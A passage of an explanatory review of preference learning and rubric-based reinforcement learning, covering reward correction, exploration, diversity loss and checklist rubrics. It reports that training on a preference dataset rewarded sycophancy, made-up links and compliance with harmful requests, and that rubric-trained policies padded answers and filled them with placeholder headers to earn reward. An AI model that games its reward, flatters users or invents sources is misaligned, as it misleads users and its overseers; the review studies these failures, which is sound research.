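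The first method compares response pairs on similar topics with the rest of the dataset, because chosen responses may be longer and so activate more features throughout the dataset. The second method starts from a type of prompt and looks for concepts that the preferences reward specifically for that type. It can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that also rewards refusing harmless requests for advice. In both methods, a language model then describes the groups of features, and people check the descriptions against examples.

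Bhalla and colleagues applied the methods to Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, and then trained Llama-3.1-8B on it to test their predictions. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. The first method's predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the features changed (R² = 0.9), and the second's for 58%. The second method is used to find rarer patterns, which often appear in only about 0.1% of the data. The test used prompts from Dolci, so the predictions might be less accurate for other kinds of prompt.

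Dolci rewarded several behaviours its developers probably did not want. Some examples taught the model to comply with unsafe requests. Others rewarded agreeing with users' speculative physics, writing fan fiction with questionable content, recognising which benchmark a question came from, and adding links to answers on sensitive topics. Nearly all the links that Bhalla and colleagues inspected were made up.

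The effect on safety appeared in all four models that Bhalla and colleagues trained, which had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. After DPO, the models complied with harmful requests more often. They also refused fewer harmless requests, so the data may have rewarded compliance in general. A developer who checked only for unnecessary refusals would have concluded that the models had improved.

Once developers know about an unwanted concept, they can subtract it from the reward:

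new reward = old reward − λ × score for the unwanted concept

λ sets the strength of the correction. With the sign reversed, the same formula can strengthen a concept that developers do want. Of the methods tested, this one was the most consistent at restoring refusals of harmful requests without adding refusals of harmless ones. Narrower behaviours were more difficult to remove. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce physics sycophancy, questionable fan fiction, benchmark recognition and invented links, and even the best correction produced a statistically significant reduction only for the links. They suspect that the other behaviours are entangled with related concepts elsewhere in the data.

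The Llama model was already highly sycophantic on general tests before DPO, when it had learned only from example answers, and DPO changed this very little. Sycophancy in a trained policy may therefore come from a stage of training before preference data is used.

### What comparisons can teach without a written standard

Comparisons can convey qualities that nobody can write down, as Bai and colleagues hoped when they left helpfulness undefined. Oprea and Bâra trace this idea to early work in robotics. Later work on summarisation found that reward models trained on comparisons reflected people's judgements better than the automatic measures of the time.

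Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that preference learning ranks responses by their average benefit if the differences between annotators amount to random noise that is equally large for every response and has a reasonably shaped distribution. If annotators broadly agree on what makes a reply patronising but sometimes misread one, their mistakes cancel out over many comparisons, and the reward model can learn to recognise patronising replies without a definition. If half of them find a gentle tone patronising and the other half find it kind, more data only gives a more precise compromise between the two groups.

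The pairs also have to separate the quality from features that usually accompany it. If the patronising reply is nearly always the longer one, the reward model may learn to penalise length. Bharadwaj and colleagues addressed this by adding pairs in which the rejected response had more of an unwanted feature. This reduced conflicts with human judgement by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. Conflicts over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models already favoured flattery less than people did and the extra pairs widened the gap. To make the pairs, someone first had to name the feature and describe it to the language model that rewrote the responses, so the developers had a written criterion even if the reward model was trained only on examples of it.

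Even a reward model that passes these tests may fail once it is used to train a policy, because the policy starts to produce responses unlike those the annotators compared. Lamparth and colleagues proved that scores on a fixed set of responses can't show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it to another feature. They recommend optimising at least two different policies against the corrected reward and checking whether their responses have become longer, more confident or more sycophantic. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it.

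## Why would a missing rubric limit the strategies a policy discovers?

A reward model scores only the responses the policy writes. Its biases affect which of those responses training reinforces, but a better kind of answer that the policy never tries gets no score. A missing rubric might therefore do further harm by giving the policy little reason or opportunity to try new kinds of answers.

A strategy is a distinct way of answering a prompt, not just a different wording of the same answer. Given the headache question, a policy might nearly always list common causes and home remedies. It could instead start by asking the person questions, such as how often they take painkillers, since taking them too often can itself cause headaches.

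The argument that a missing rubric keeps such strategies out of reach combines ideas from several papers:

1. Training mainly reinforces responses that the policy has sampled. A strategy that it hardly ever samples has little chance to grow, but a written criterion in the prompt would make the policy sample it more often.
2. When a rare strategy does turn up, its reward has to differ from those of the other rollouts. A coarse overall score may give them all the same mark, while separate criteria could distinguish them.
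3. Training pulls the policy towards high rewards but also holds it close to where it started. If the reward doesn't favour the rare strategy, it stays rare.

### Rare strategies seldom appear in a group

Suppose the policy interviews the person in 1% of its responses. The chance that a group of eight rollouts contains at least one interview is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. If developers add "Ask how often the person takes painkillers" to the prompt, and this raises the interview rate to 30%, that chance rises to 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%.

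Larger groups help only a little. With the 32 rollouts per prompt that Bhattarai and colleagues used, the chance of seeing an interview without the criterion is still only 28%. For a 95% chance, developers would need 299 rollouts without the criterion and nine with it.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, sum up the problem as "what cannot be explored cannot be learned". *The Invisible Leash* (2025) distinguishes more carefully between what a model could produce in principle and what turns up in a finite number of samples. Many correct answers have a probability above zero but are too unlikely to appear in practice.

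Training can still change the probability of a response that the policy has never sampled, because all responses depend on the same parameters. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, use a standard approximation for this effect. After an update on response j, the log-probability of response i changes by about:

η × advantage(j) × (gᵢ · gⱼ)

Here η is the learning rate, and gᵢ is the direction of parameter change that raises the probability of response i fastest. Reinforcing response j also makes i more likely if gᵢ and gⱼ point in similar directions, and less likely if they point in opposite directions.

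Huang and colleagues define a strategy as a group of responses that react to updates in nearly the same way. On maths problems, they found that solutions using the same method reinforced one another, while those using different methods had weak or negative effects on one another. If the same holds for medical advice, reinforcing a good list of home remedies would do little to reinforce the interview and might make it rarer.

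A hint in the prompt can only help if the policy can carry out the strategy once it has started. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) tested this with arithmetic problems that had several families of valid solution. During training, the policy became less likely to start on the alternative families. The largest drop was on the first number, which determined the family, while the policy's ability to continue the calculation declined much less. When the researchers inserted a minimal opening into the policy's own failed attempts, it completed 17.6% of them correctly. With shorter cues that contained no arithmetic, it completed none correctly. The openings were inserted into the response, not the prompt, but the result suggests that a specific hint such as "Ask about painkillers" is more likely to work than a general one such as "Be thorough".

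*RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how slow the search can be when only the grader has the rubric. Before training, all eight sampled responses failed a health criterion that required a medical disclaimer and a consultation with an obstetrician before travel. After 300 steps of training with only the grader seeing the rubric, five of the eight still failed. When Hou and colleagues also showed the policy some of the criteria it kept missing, early in training, none of the eight failed. This is a single criterion in a case study, and the policy made some progress without seeing it.

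The 94% in the headache example also applies only while the criterion is in the prompt. Users don't usually attach a rubric to their questions, so the policy has to learn to interview people when the prompt mentions only the headache. Zhou and colleagues try to teach this by sampling responses with criteria in the prompt, then computing the update as if the policy had seen only the original question.

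### Equal scores teach nothing

Suppose an interview does turn up in a group of eight, and a judge without a rubric gives every response 7 out of 10. All eight advantages are zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. If a judge with a rubric scores the interview above the other seven and gives those seven equal scores, the interview's advantage is √7, or about 2.6. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the interview gets the same advantage however large its lead is.

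The risk of a tie depends on how finely the reward separates responses. If a prompt has 20 criteria and the policy meets each one independently 80% of the time, only 1.2% of its responses will meet all 20. If a perfect response earns 1 and any other earns 0, 91% of groups of eight responses will contain only zeros. If the reward is instead the share of criteria met, all eight will tie in only about one group in 100,000.

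Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) make the same point about expert-written rubrics in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*. A response that meets 28 of 30 criteria gets a higher reward than one that meets 15, although both would fail an all-or-nothing test. Their employer, Surge AI, sells training data, but the arithmetic is the same whoever wrote the criteria.

However, this calculation compares a rubric with a pass-or-fail check, which isn't the usual alternative for open-ended prompts. A reward model's score has many decimal places, so exact ties are rare, but near-ties are a problem. Suppose four headache responses score 3.20, 3.21, 3.19 and 3.20. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 0, 1.4, −1.4 and 0. The update is as large as if the scores were far apart, even though under the Bradley-Terry formula an annotator would prefer the best response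 to the worst only 50.5% of the time. Without a rubric, a judge that gives whole-number marks may score every response in a group the same, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from, while a reward model may reinforce noise.

Rubrics also produce ties, especially once the policy has improved. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an excellent response and a merely great one can easily get the same rubric score. It also shows mathematically that errors in scoring the best responses do the most damage, because training gives those responses the most weight.

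To break these ties, a language model compared two strong responses and turned the differences into new criteria. On health questions, a policy trained with the initial rubrics beat a reference model in 21.7% of comparisons, and one trained with criteria drawn from four pairs of great and diverse responses won 34.4%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so part of the gain may reflect its own preferences.

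### What happens to a rare strategy in the long run

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities have moved. Training maximises the expected reward minus this penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

For a single prompt, we can find the best policy by setting the derivative of this objective to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one. This gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, and therefore:

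π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the probability of response y under the starting policy, π(y) is its probability at the optimum, and r(y) is its reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the derivation and describes the optimum as the starting policy tilted exponentially by the reward.

Suppose the policy starts with lists in 95% of its responses and interviews in 5%, and every response with the same strategy gets the same reward. With β = 0.1, the optimum depends on the difference between the two rewards:

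| Reward for an interview, compared with a list | Share of interviews at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.5 lower | 0.04% |
| Equal | 5% |
| 0.1 higher | 13% |
| 0.3 higher | 51% |
| 0.5 higher | 89% |

When both strategies earn the same reward, the exponential factor cancels and the odds stay the same. A reward lead of 0.5 for the interview multiplies its odds by exp(5), or about 148, which takes them from 19 to 1 against to nearly 8 to 1 in favour.

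This is the strongest case for the claim that rubrics matter. If the reward doesn't depend on whether a response asks about painkillers, interviews stay at 5% of responses. A rubric that gives that question enough weight could make interviews the usual response. A reward model that scores confident lists 0.5 higher would almost eliminate them.

But the formula describes a finished optimisation, while training uses a limited number of samples. If the policy never samples an interview, the reward can't reinforce one, so the optimum of 89% is of little use.

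Equal rewards also protect a rare strategy less than the table suggests. Without the KL penalty, the objective gives every mixture of equally rewarded strategies the same value, so nothing restores a strategy that has become rarer by chance. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single outcome to maximising expected reward, and notes that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity kept falling without the penalty, while a policy trained with it kept some of the base model's diversity but did less well on the training tasks.

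Even a penalty that works perfectly only preserves the original imbalance. If interviews and lists are equally good, a policy that starts with a 95 to 5 split between them should end with the same split. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen et al. (2026) argue that the objective itself causes a loss of diversity, whichever algorithm optimises it. They propose rescaling the rewards so that the target gives substantial probability to every high-reward region.

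A rubric wouldn't necessarily keep a policy from settling on a few strategies. In *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), a model built to solve database problems in five styles mostly used one after GRPO with the usual KL penalty, even though database queries can often be checked exactly.

A more discriminating rubric may make the policy lose its other strategies faster. Huang and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions, that if the best strategy's lead is large enough compared with β, the optimum puts nearly all the probability on that strategy. In the headache example, a lead of 1.0 would raise the probability of an interview to 99.9%. The policy would have discovered a better strategy but almost abandoned the one it started with, which might be worse for someone who only wanted a quick answer.

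### When a rubric narrows the search

Giving a rubric only to the grader does not change the first batch of rollouts. After that, the rubric's effect depends on which responses the policy happens to sample and how the scores for each criterion add together.

Under the earlier rubric, a response to the headache question that lists the warning signs gets four points. Another that recommends seeing a doctor (three points) and keeping a headache diary (one point) also gets four, so both have a reward of 0.4. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that if GRPO adds up the rewards before comparing responses, those with the same weighted total get the same advantage, whichever criteria they meet. An ordinary additive rubric therefore has no bonus for variety. Eight identical responses with a reward of 0.9 have the same average reward as eight that reach 0.9 in different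 ways.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to preserve more of this information by normalising each criterion separately within the group before adding the results. In one of their examples, two responses meet only the first criterion and a third meets only the second. With equal weights, the method doesn't break the tie between these responses, although Liu and colleagues present it as doing so. The advantages for the two criteria are (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) and (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41), which cancel exactly.

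Their method can break ties when there are more than two criteria. Suppose that out of four responses, one lists warning signs, one asks about painkillers and two recommend an appointment. Each meets one of three equally weighted criteria, so GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. Normalising each criterion separately gives 0.15 to the response that lists warning signs and the one that asks about painkillers, and −0.15 to each that recommends an appointment. In this case, the method slightly favours responses that meet a criterion the others miss.

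Additive scoring can also lead the policy to discover that it can pad its answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a policy trained with a checklist answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case. It could make up for the missing points by adding material nobody had asked for.

A fixed rubric can have a similar effect on format. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes policies that eventually filled their responses with repeated headers and placeholder lists. When the researchers left out a random selection of criteria at each step, no shortcut earned a reward every time. On science prompts, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its next-token choices are, was 0.347 and 0.356 with two versions of this method and 0.295 with a fixed rubric. Differences in wording also raise entropy, so the increase doesn't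 show that the policy used more strategies.

Showing the rubric to the policy has a more immediate effect on what it samples, for better or worse. Suppose the author of the headache rubric had thought only of answers that list causes and remedies. With that checklist in the prompt, the probability of an interview might fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one in a group of eight samples from 7.7% to 0.8%.

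Even a good checklist can be too long. Hou and colleagues showed the policy one, five, ten or all of the criteria its rollouts had missed, and five worked best on two writing benchmarks. They suggest a single criterion may reflect a mistake by the judge, while a long list brings in minor or competing requirements. Zhou and colleagues give each rollout in a group a different share of the rubric, from all of it to none, which leaves some room for answers the rubric's author didn't expect.

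More varied rollouts don't guarantee a better policy, however. Huang and colleagues gave a policy short descriptions of four possible methods for each maths problem, with a separate group of rollouts for each method. Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO scored 43.3% on problems from the 2026 AIME, a US mathematics competition, both with and without these descriptions. It reached 56.7% only when the researchers also added a penalty to stop any one method from growing faster than the others. The descriptions named methods, not criteria, so the experiment doesn't test rubrics directly, but it is evidence that showing a policy more options isn't enough.

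### Which form of the claim survives

Training reinforces a strategy only if the policy samples it and the grader recognises its value. Suppose that when an interview appears in a group, a judge scores it above the other responses 20% of the time without a rubric and 90% of the time with one. The table combines these invented percentages with the earlier chances of 7.7% and 94% that an interview appears, and shows the number of groups out of 1,000 in which training would reinforce the interview.

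| | Judge without a rubric | Judge with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Policy sees only the question | 15 | 70 |
| Policy also sees the criterion | 188 | 848 |

The claim holds in a modest form when the grader has the rubric. The rubric helps training reinforce a good strategy when one appears, and over many updates that strategy can become common. But if the strategy almost never appears, even the most precise rubric makes little difference. If the policy already interviews people in 30% of its responses, 94% of groups contain an interview, and a sound reward model might be enough without a rubric.

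The claim is stronger when the policy is shown the specification, because that can change its first rollouts. The claim still holds only if the criterion names something the usual answers lack, the policy can do it, and the behaviour carries over to prompts without the criterion.

A missing specification should therefore limit discovery most when a good strategy is rare but easy to describe, as in the headache example. But a rubric won't include a strategy its author hasn't thought of, and a policy that has to follow a detailed checklist may be less likely to find that strategy than one that is given only the question.

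## How much diversity do trained policies lose, and is the missing standard to blame?

If missing rubrics keep policies from finding new strategies, trained policies should give less varied answers than the models they started from, and the loss should be largest where nobody wrote down a standard. Researchers have often observed an overall loss. But policies also lose variety when they train on maths problems whose answers a program can check, so missing rubrics can't be the only cause.

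### How researchers measure diversity

To measure diversity, researchers usually sample several responses to the same prompt, often 16. To measure variety of wording, they count distinct words and short phrases, adjusting for length. To measure variety of meaning, they use a small language model to turn each response into a list of numbers called an embedding, then subtract the average similarity between the embeddings from 1. Another measure uses a model that detects whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and gives a higher score for more contradictions. The Vendi score converts the embedding similarities into an effective number of different responses, which for 16 responses ranges from 1 (all identical) to 16 (nothing in common).

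These measures can give different results. Sixteen lists of headache remedies may share hardly any phrases and still all use the same strategy. An interview and a list may have similar embeddings because both are about headaches. Wrong answers also add variety, so a policy that makes fewer mistakes can look less diverse. To count strategies, someone has to decide when two responses use different ones.

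For tasks with a clear test of success, researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a policy solves a problem with probability p and the attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a policy solves each of two maths problems in 10% of attempts before training, and afterwards always solves one and never solves the other.

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
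|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| After training | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Training made the policy five times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but the untrained policy is more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. However, a policy that always solved both problems with the same method would have a pass@k of 100% and no variety of strategy.

### At which stage does diversity fall?

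Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then applied RLHF with a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The summaries varied much less in wording and meaning after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone, though a measure based on contradictions showed no meaningful difference. RLHF also improved the summaries, including those of news articles, which weren't in the training data.

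The annotators who made those comparisons had written criteria for good summaries, so a general standard for annotators didn't prevent the loss of diversity. However, the criteria weren't a rubric for each post, and the reward model never received them.

Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model, without reinforcement learning. Across posts, these picks were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary samples from that model, while the RLHF policy's summaries were slightly less varied. The reward model's preferences therefore can't fully explain why RLHF made summaries of different posts more alike.

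Because Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, their results don't show how much diversity the fine-tuning had already removed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured each stage separately in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They used Olmo 3, a set of open models whose developers released a copy after every stage. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from a broader set of examples. Both then went through DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The table shows how much of the original model's diversity of meaning each stage removed or restored, averaged over 15 tasks.

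| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
| DPO | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Remaining | 38% | 34% |

Models that went straight to reinforcement learning, without the other two stages, kept 93%.

Most of the Think model's loss of diversity came before anyone scored a response, so a missing rubric for the grader can't have caused it directly. The model may have inherited some of the loss from the models that wrote its training examples, which had been through post-training themselves. The comparison is also not a clean experiment, because the two versions differ in their data and one starts from the other. By contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026)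 reports that models could be too uniform or too varied compared with their target, and that supervised fine-tuning could correct both.

Olmo 3 also shows that varied wording can be a misleading sign of diversity. On creative-writing prompts, the Think model's stories became more varied in wording (its diversity score rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but more alike in meaning (that score fell from 0.54 to 0.20). Even so, a model judge preferred the stories from the trained Think and Instruct models to the original model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The models trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their diversity on these prompts but won only about half of their comparisons, as we'd expect if their training didn't reward good stories.

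Some of the lost diversity came from incorrect responses. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems.

### Annotators' taste for familiar text

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper from 2025, attributes much of the loss of diversity to this taste, which it calls typicality bias. It models the reward for a response y as:

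r(y) = true quality(y) + α × log π₀(y)

Here π₀(y) is the probability of the response under the original model, which stands in for how typical the text is. If α is above zero, annotators give typical text extra credit. Substituting this reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(true quality(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

In the earlier example of equally good lists and interviews, the 95 to 5 split stays the same without typicality bias, because γ is 1. If α equals β, γ is 2, which squares the odds. If we treat each strategy as a single response, the odds against an interview rise from 19:1 to 361:1, and interviews fall to about 0.3% of answers. A small preference for familiar text can therefore nearly eliminate an equally good strategy.

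To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Annotators tended to rate the more typical response in each pair as more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which original model supplied the probabilities.

But two equally correct answers may differ in clarity or completeness, so typical text may have deserved some of its higher ratings. The estimates also can't be used in the formula for γ, because they are based on the average log-probability per token and HelpSteer's rating scale, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response and the reward model's scale. The experiment supports a positive α but doesn't show how strongly α sharpens a real policy.

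Of the proposed causes, typicality bias has the clearest connection to missing standards. An annotator who must pick the better response without a list of criteria can easily favor the more familiar one. Using a rubric to check only whether a response lists warning signs leaves less room for this bias, though a model judge may still be more likely to mark a criterion as met when the wording is familiar.

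A rubric doesn't stop training from favouring a single kind of answer, however. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that when people disagree, RLHF and DPO with a KL penalty greatly over-represent the majority's preference. If 60% of annotators prefer lists to interviews, the Bradley-Terry formula gives lists a reward 0.41 higher. With β = 0.1 and a starting policy that writes each equally often, the optimal policy writes lists 98% of the time. A rubric that gave lists the same reward advantage would produce the same result.

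*Verbalized Sampling* also proposes a remedy of the same name that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. Averaged across models, this raised the diversity of meaning from 11.4% to 21.9% for poems, from 22.2% to 34.7% for stories and from 30.0% to 62.5% for jokes. Asking for several responses without probabilities raised these scores to 18.3%, 29.6% and 58.8%, so most of the gain came from requesting a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that the method performed similarly to, or worse than, a prompt that asked for all the answers.

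A prompt that asks for several answers can bring back ones that the policy rarely gives when it answers once. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that changes made when the model is used can't fix the loss on their own, but they tested only suppressing the model's reasoning, not asking for several answers. Still, a prompt can't always restore variety. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls on prompts for which every option should have been equally likely.

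### Exact rewards can also narrow a policy

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained models solved more maths problems when given a single attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths benchmark, with 128 attempts per problem, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. Results on code and on problems with images followed the same pattern.

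In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. On a competition test, nearly all the problems a trained model could solve were ones its original model could also solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that training mostly made the policy more likely to use solutions it could already produce.

With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 school maths problems that it rarely got right. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning.

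They also tested a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions. It beat its original model at every number of attempts they tried, which suggests that new strategies can come from outside the policy.

The disagreement over these results stems partly from the earlier distinction between what a model could produce in principle and what it produces in practice. Yue and colleagues also left open whether much longer training would change the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original abilities when the training follows a curriculum.

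The loss can also spread to problems the policy hasn't solved yet. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that as a policy settled on answers to the problems it could solve, it also gave fewer different answers to the unsolved ones. It still needed to explore those problems, since no answer to them had earned a reward.

An exact check doesn't always have such a large effect. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, the Instruct model lost 37% of the original diversity of meaning on school maths problems to reinforcement learning, but the models trained only with verifiable rewards kept 93% across all tasks. The starting point and the data seem to matter as well as the reward.

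A maths checker specifies the answer but not the method, which someone could cite in defence of the missing-rubric explanation. But a criterion for one method would make the policy favour that method. Adding a criterion for each method still wouldn't reward the policy for using different methods in different responses, as the earlier argument about additive rubrics showed.

### Entropy and the KL penalty

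Reinforcement learning can reduce a policy's diversity through a feedback loop. Each update makes rewarded responses more likely, so the next batch contains more of them and fewer alternatives, and the policy's entropy usually falls. *PRISM* (2026) describes a possible end state in which all the reward comes from variants of one solution and the policy stops improving.

Yue and colleagues tested how much of the loss comes from reduced entropy. They sampled more randomly from the trained policy until its entropy matched the original model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained lower than the original's, so reduced entropy accounts for only part of the loss. Changing the algorithm made little difference. Across six algorithms, the trained policy's pass@1 was about 43 to 44 percentage points below the original model's pass@256 on the main test set. Using 32 rollouts per prompt instead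 of eight helped a little, but the original model still did better with enough attempts.

A KL penalty should preserve some variety by keeping the policy close to its starting point, and it did in the planning experiments described earlier. Elsewhere it had the opposite effect. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell sharply. Kirk and colleagues found that a larger penalty made summaries both worse and less varied. Another form of the penalty, forward KL, penalises a policy for abandoning responses that the reference model would give. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites work in which forward KL increased diversity but made the responses worse.

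### Rewarding variety without a rubric

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each response separately, so a policy gains nothing by giving several different good answers. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, score a set of responses together:

score of the set = average reward × diversity

Both factors range from 0 to 1. Diversity is the share of responses in the set that are distinct in kind, or zero if they are all the same. Every response in the set receives the same advantage, which is the set's score minus the average score of the sets sampled for that prompt.

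Suppose one set contains four lists of headache remedies, each with a reward of 0.6. Its average reward is 0.6, but its diversity is zero, so it scores zero. Another set contains three such lists and an interview with a reward of 0.2. Its average reward is 0.5, and two distinct strategies among four responses give a diversity of 0.5, so it scores 0.25. The average of the two scores is 0.125, which gives the interview an advantage of +0.125. GRPO would have made the interview less likely because its reward is lower than that of the lists. Under the polychromic objective, the policy keeps producing interviews and has a chance to get better at them.

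Hamid and colleagues also proved, for a simplified one-step task, that once a successful action becomes likely enough, the objective stops concentrating probability further on that action alone.

They tested the method in simple grid worlds, where an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". Two attempts counted as distinct if the agent visited different sets of rooms. The table shows the policy's success rates before reinforcement learning and after training with standard PPO, standard REINFORCE with a bonus for trying rare actions, and the polychromic version of PPO.

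| Task | Before | PPO | REINFORCE with bonus | Polychromic PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 34.2% | 46.2% | 73.4% | 80.2% |
| Pickup | 21.4% | 33.4% | 56.0% | 63.2% |
| Synthseq | 20.2% | 32.2% | 47.8% | 47.0% |
| Bosslevel | 20.6% | 38.8% | 36.4% | 45.2% |
| Four Rooms | 70.4% | 89.2% | 92.6% | 92.4% |

When allowed k attempts, the polychromic policy matched or beat the original policy at almost every value of k, while ordinary PPO and REINFORCE fell behind it at large values. It also did better when the agent started in an unfamiliar room, succeeding in 60.6% of these attempts on the Goto task, compared with 30.2% for the original policy and 21.1% for PPO. On a separate task of finding triangles in a graph, it produced slightly fewer valid answers than PPO but more varied ones.

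These results show that changing the objective can preserve coverage without changing the standard for an individual response. But the grid-world policies were small networks trained on expert demonstrations, not chatbots. The method needs no rubric for quality, but applying it to the headache question would require someone to define what counts as a distinct strategy. A program can list the rooms an agent visited, but a person or a model would have to decide whether a response that asks one question and then lists remedies counts as an interview.

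### How to isolate the effect of the missing standard

To isolate the effect of a missing rubric, researchers would train several copies of one model with the same prompts, algorithm, KL penalty, number of rollouts and judge. The judge would give one group of copies a holistic score, score a second with a rubric written for each prompt, and score a third with a generic rubric that has the same number of criteria. The third group is needed because any list of criteria produces finer scores than a single mark. If only the rubrics written for each prompt preserved more strategies, their content would be the likely reason. All the policies would see only the prompt, because adding the rubric to it changes what they sample and would need a separate test.

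The researchers would also have to compare policies of equal quality. Policies may lose diversity as they improve, so the one that learned faster could look less diverse only because it had improved more. People who didn't know how each policy was trained could rate the responses and count the strategies used in the good ones. If the policies trained with holistic scores interviewed people in 0.3% of good responses to the headache question, and those trained with rubrics did so in 5%, the missing standard would be responsible for much of the difference. If interviews became equally rare in both groups, something else would have caused the loss.

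A cheaper version could use maths problems with known answers. For some copies of the model, the judge would check responses against these answers; for the others, it would give holistic scores without seeing the answers. Researchers could then compare the trained policies' pass@k on new problems.

None of the studies by Kirk, Karouzos, Yue and their colleagues varied the written standard alone. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) comes a little closer, because it reports entropy separately for tasks graded with and without a known answer. Its proposed method led to lower entropy than a baseline on tasks with a known answer or an exact check, and higher entropy on those without. But the paper compares two training methods, and the groups contain different tasks, so the results don't show what adding a standard to the same prompt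 would do.

Gunjal and colleagues' experiment already includes two of the necessary conditions, a judge with a rubric for each prompt and a judge that gives a holistic score. They compared how well the resulting policies answered. A first test could sample 16 responses per prompt from each policy and count the strategies, which would take relatively little compute.

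## How can a specification be written for a prompt that has none?

The question about the three-week headache barely indicates what a good answer would contain, so anyone writing a rubric for it needs information from elsewhere. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts criteria by source: the task itself, the responses that models produce, or outside knowledge such as professional standards.

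Developers have used four methods. A language model can derive the criteria from the prompt alone, or from the prompt and a reference answer. Experts can write them. Developers can also try to infer the criteria behind preferences they have already collected.

### Deriving criteria from the prompt

A language model can write a rubric for the headache question in seconds, but if it sees only the question, the rubric may do little more than restate it. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares this direct method with one that also shows the model responses of varying quality. Four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters write the responses, and a 72-billion-parameter model writes a checklist of the ways a response could fail. If one of the small models told the person they probably had a brain tumour, the checklist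 would be more likely to include a criterion about alarming people without good reason.

The researchers judged both kinds of checklist for 50 prompts. They preferred the response-based checklists in 56% of cases and the direct ones in 38%, and the biggest difference was in whether each item tested only one thing. On FollowBench, which tests how well models follow several constraints at once, the policy trained with response-based checklists satisfied every constraint in 75.3% of cases, compared with 72.8% for the policy trained with direct ones. The two policies scored almost the same on InFoBench, a similar test.

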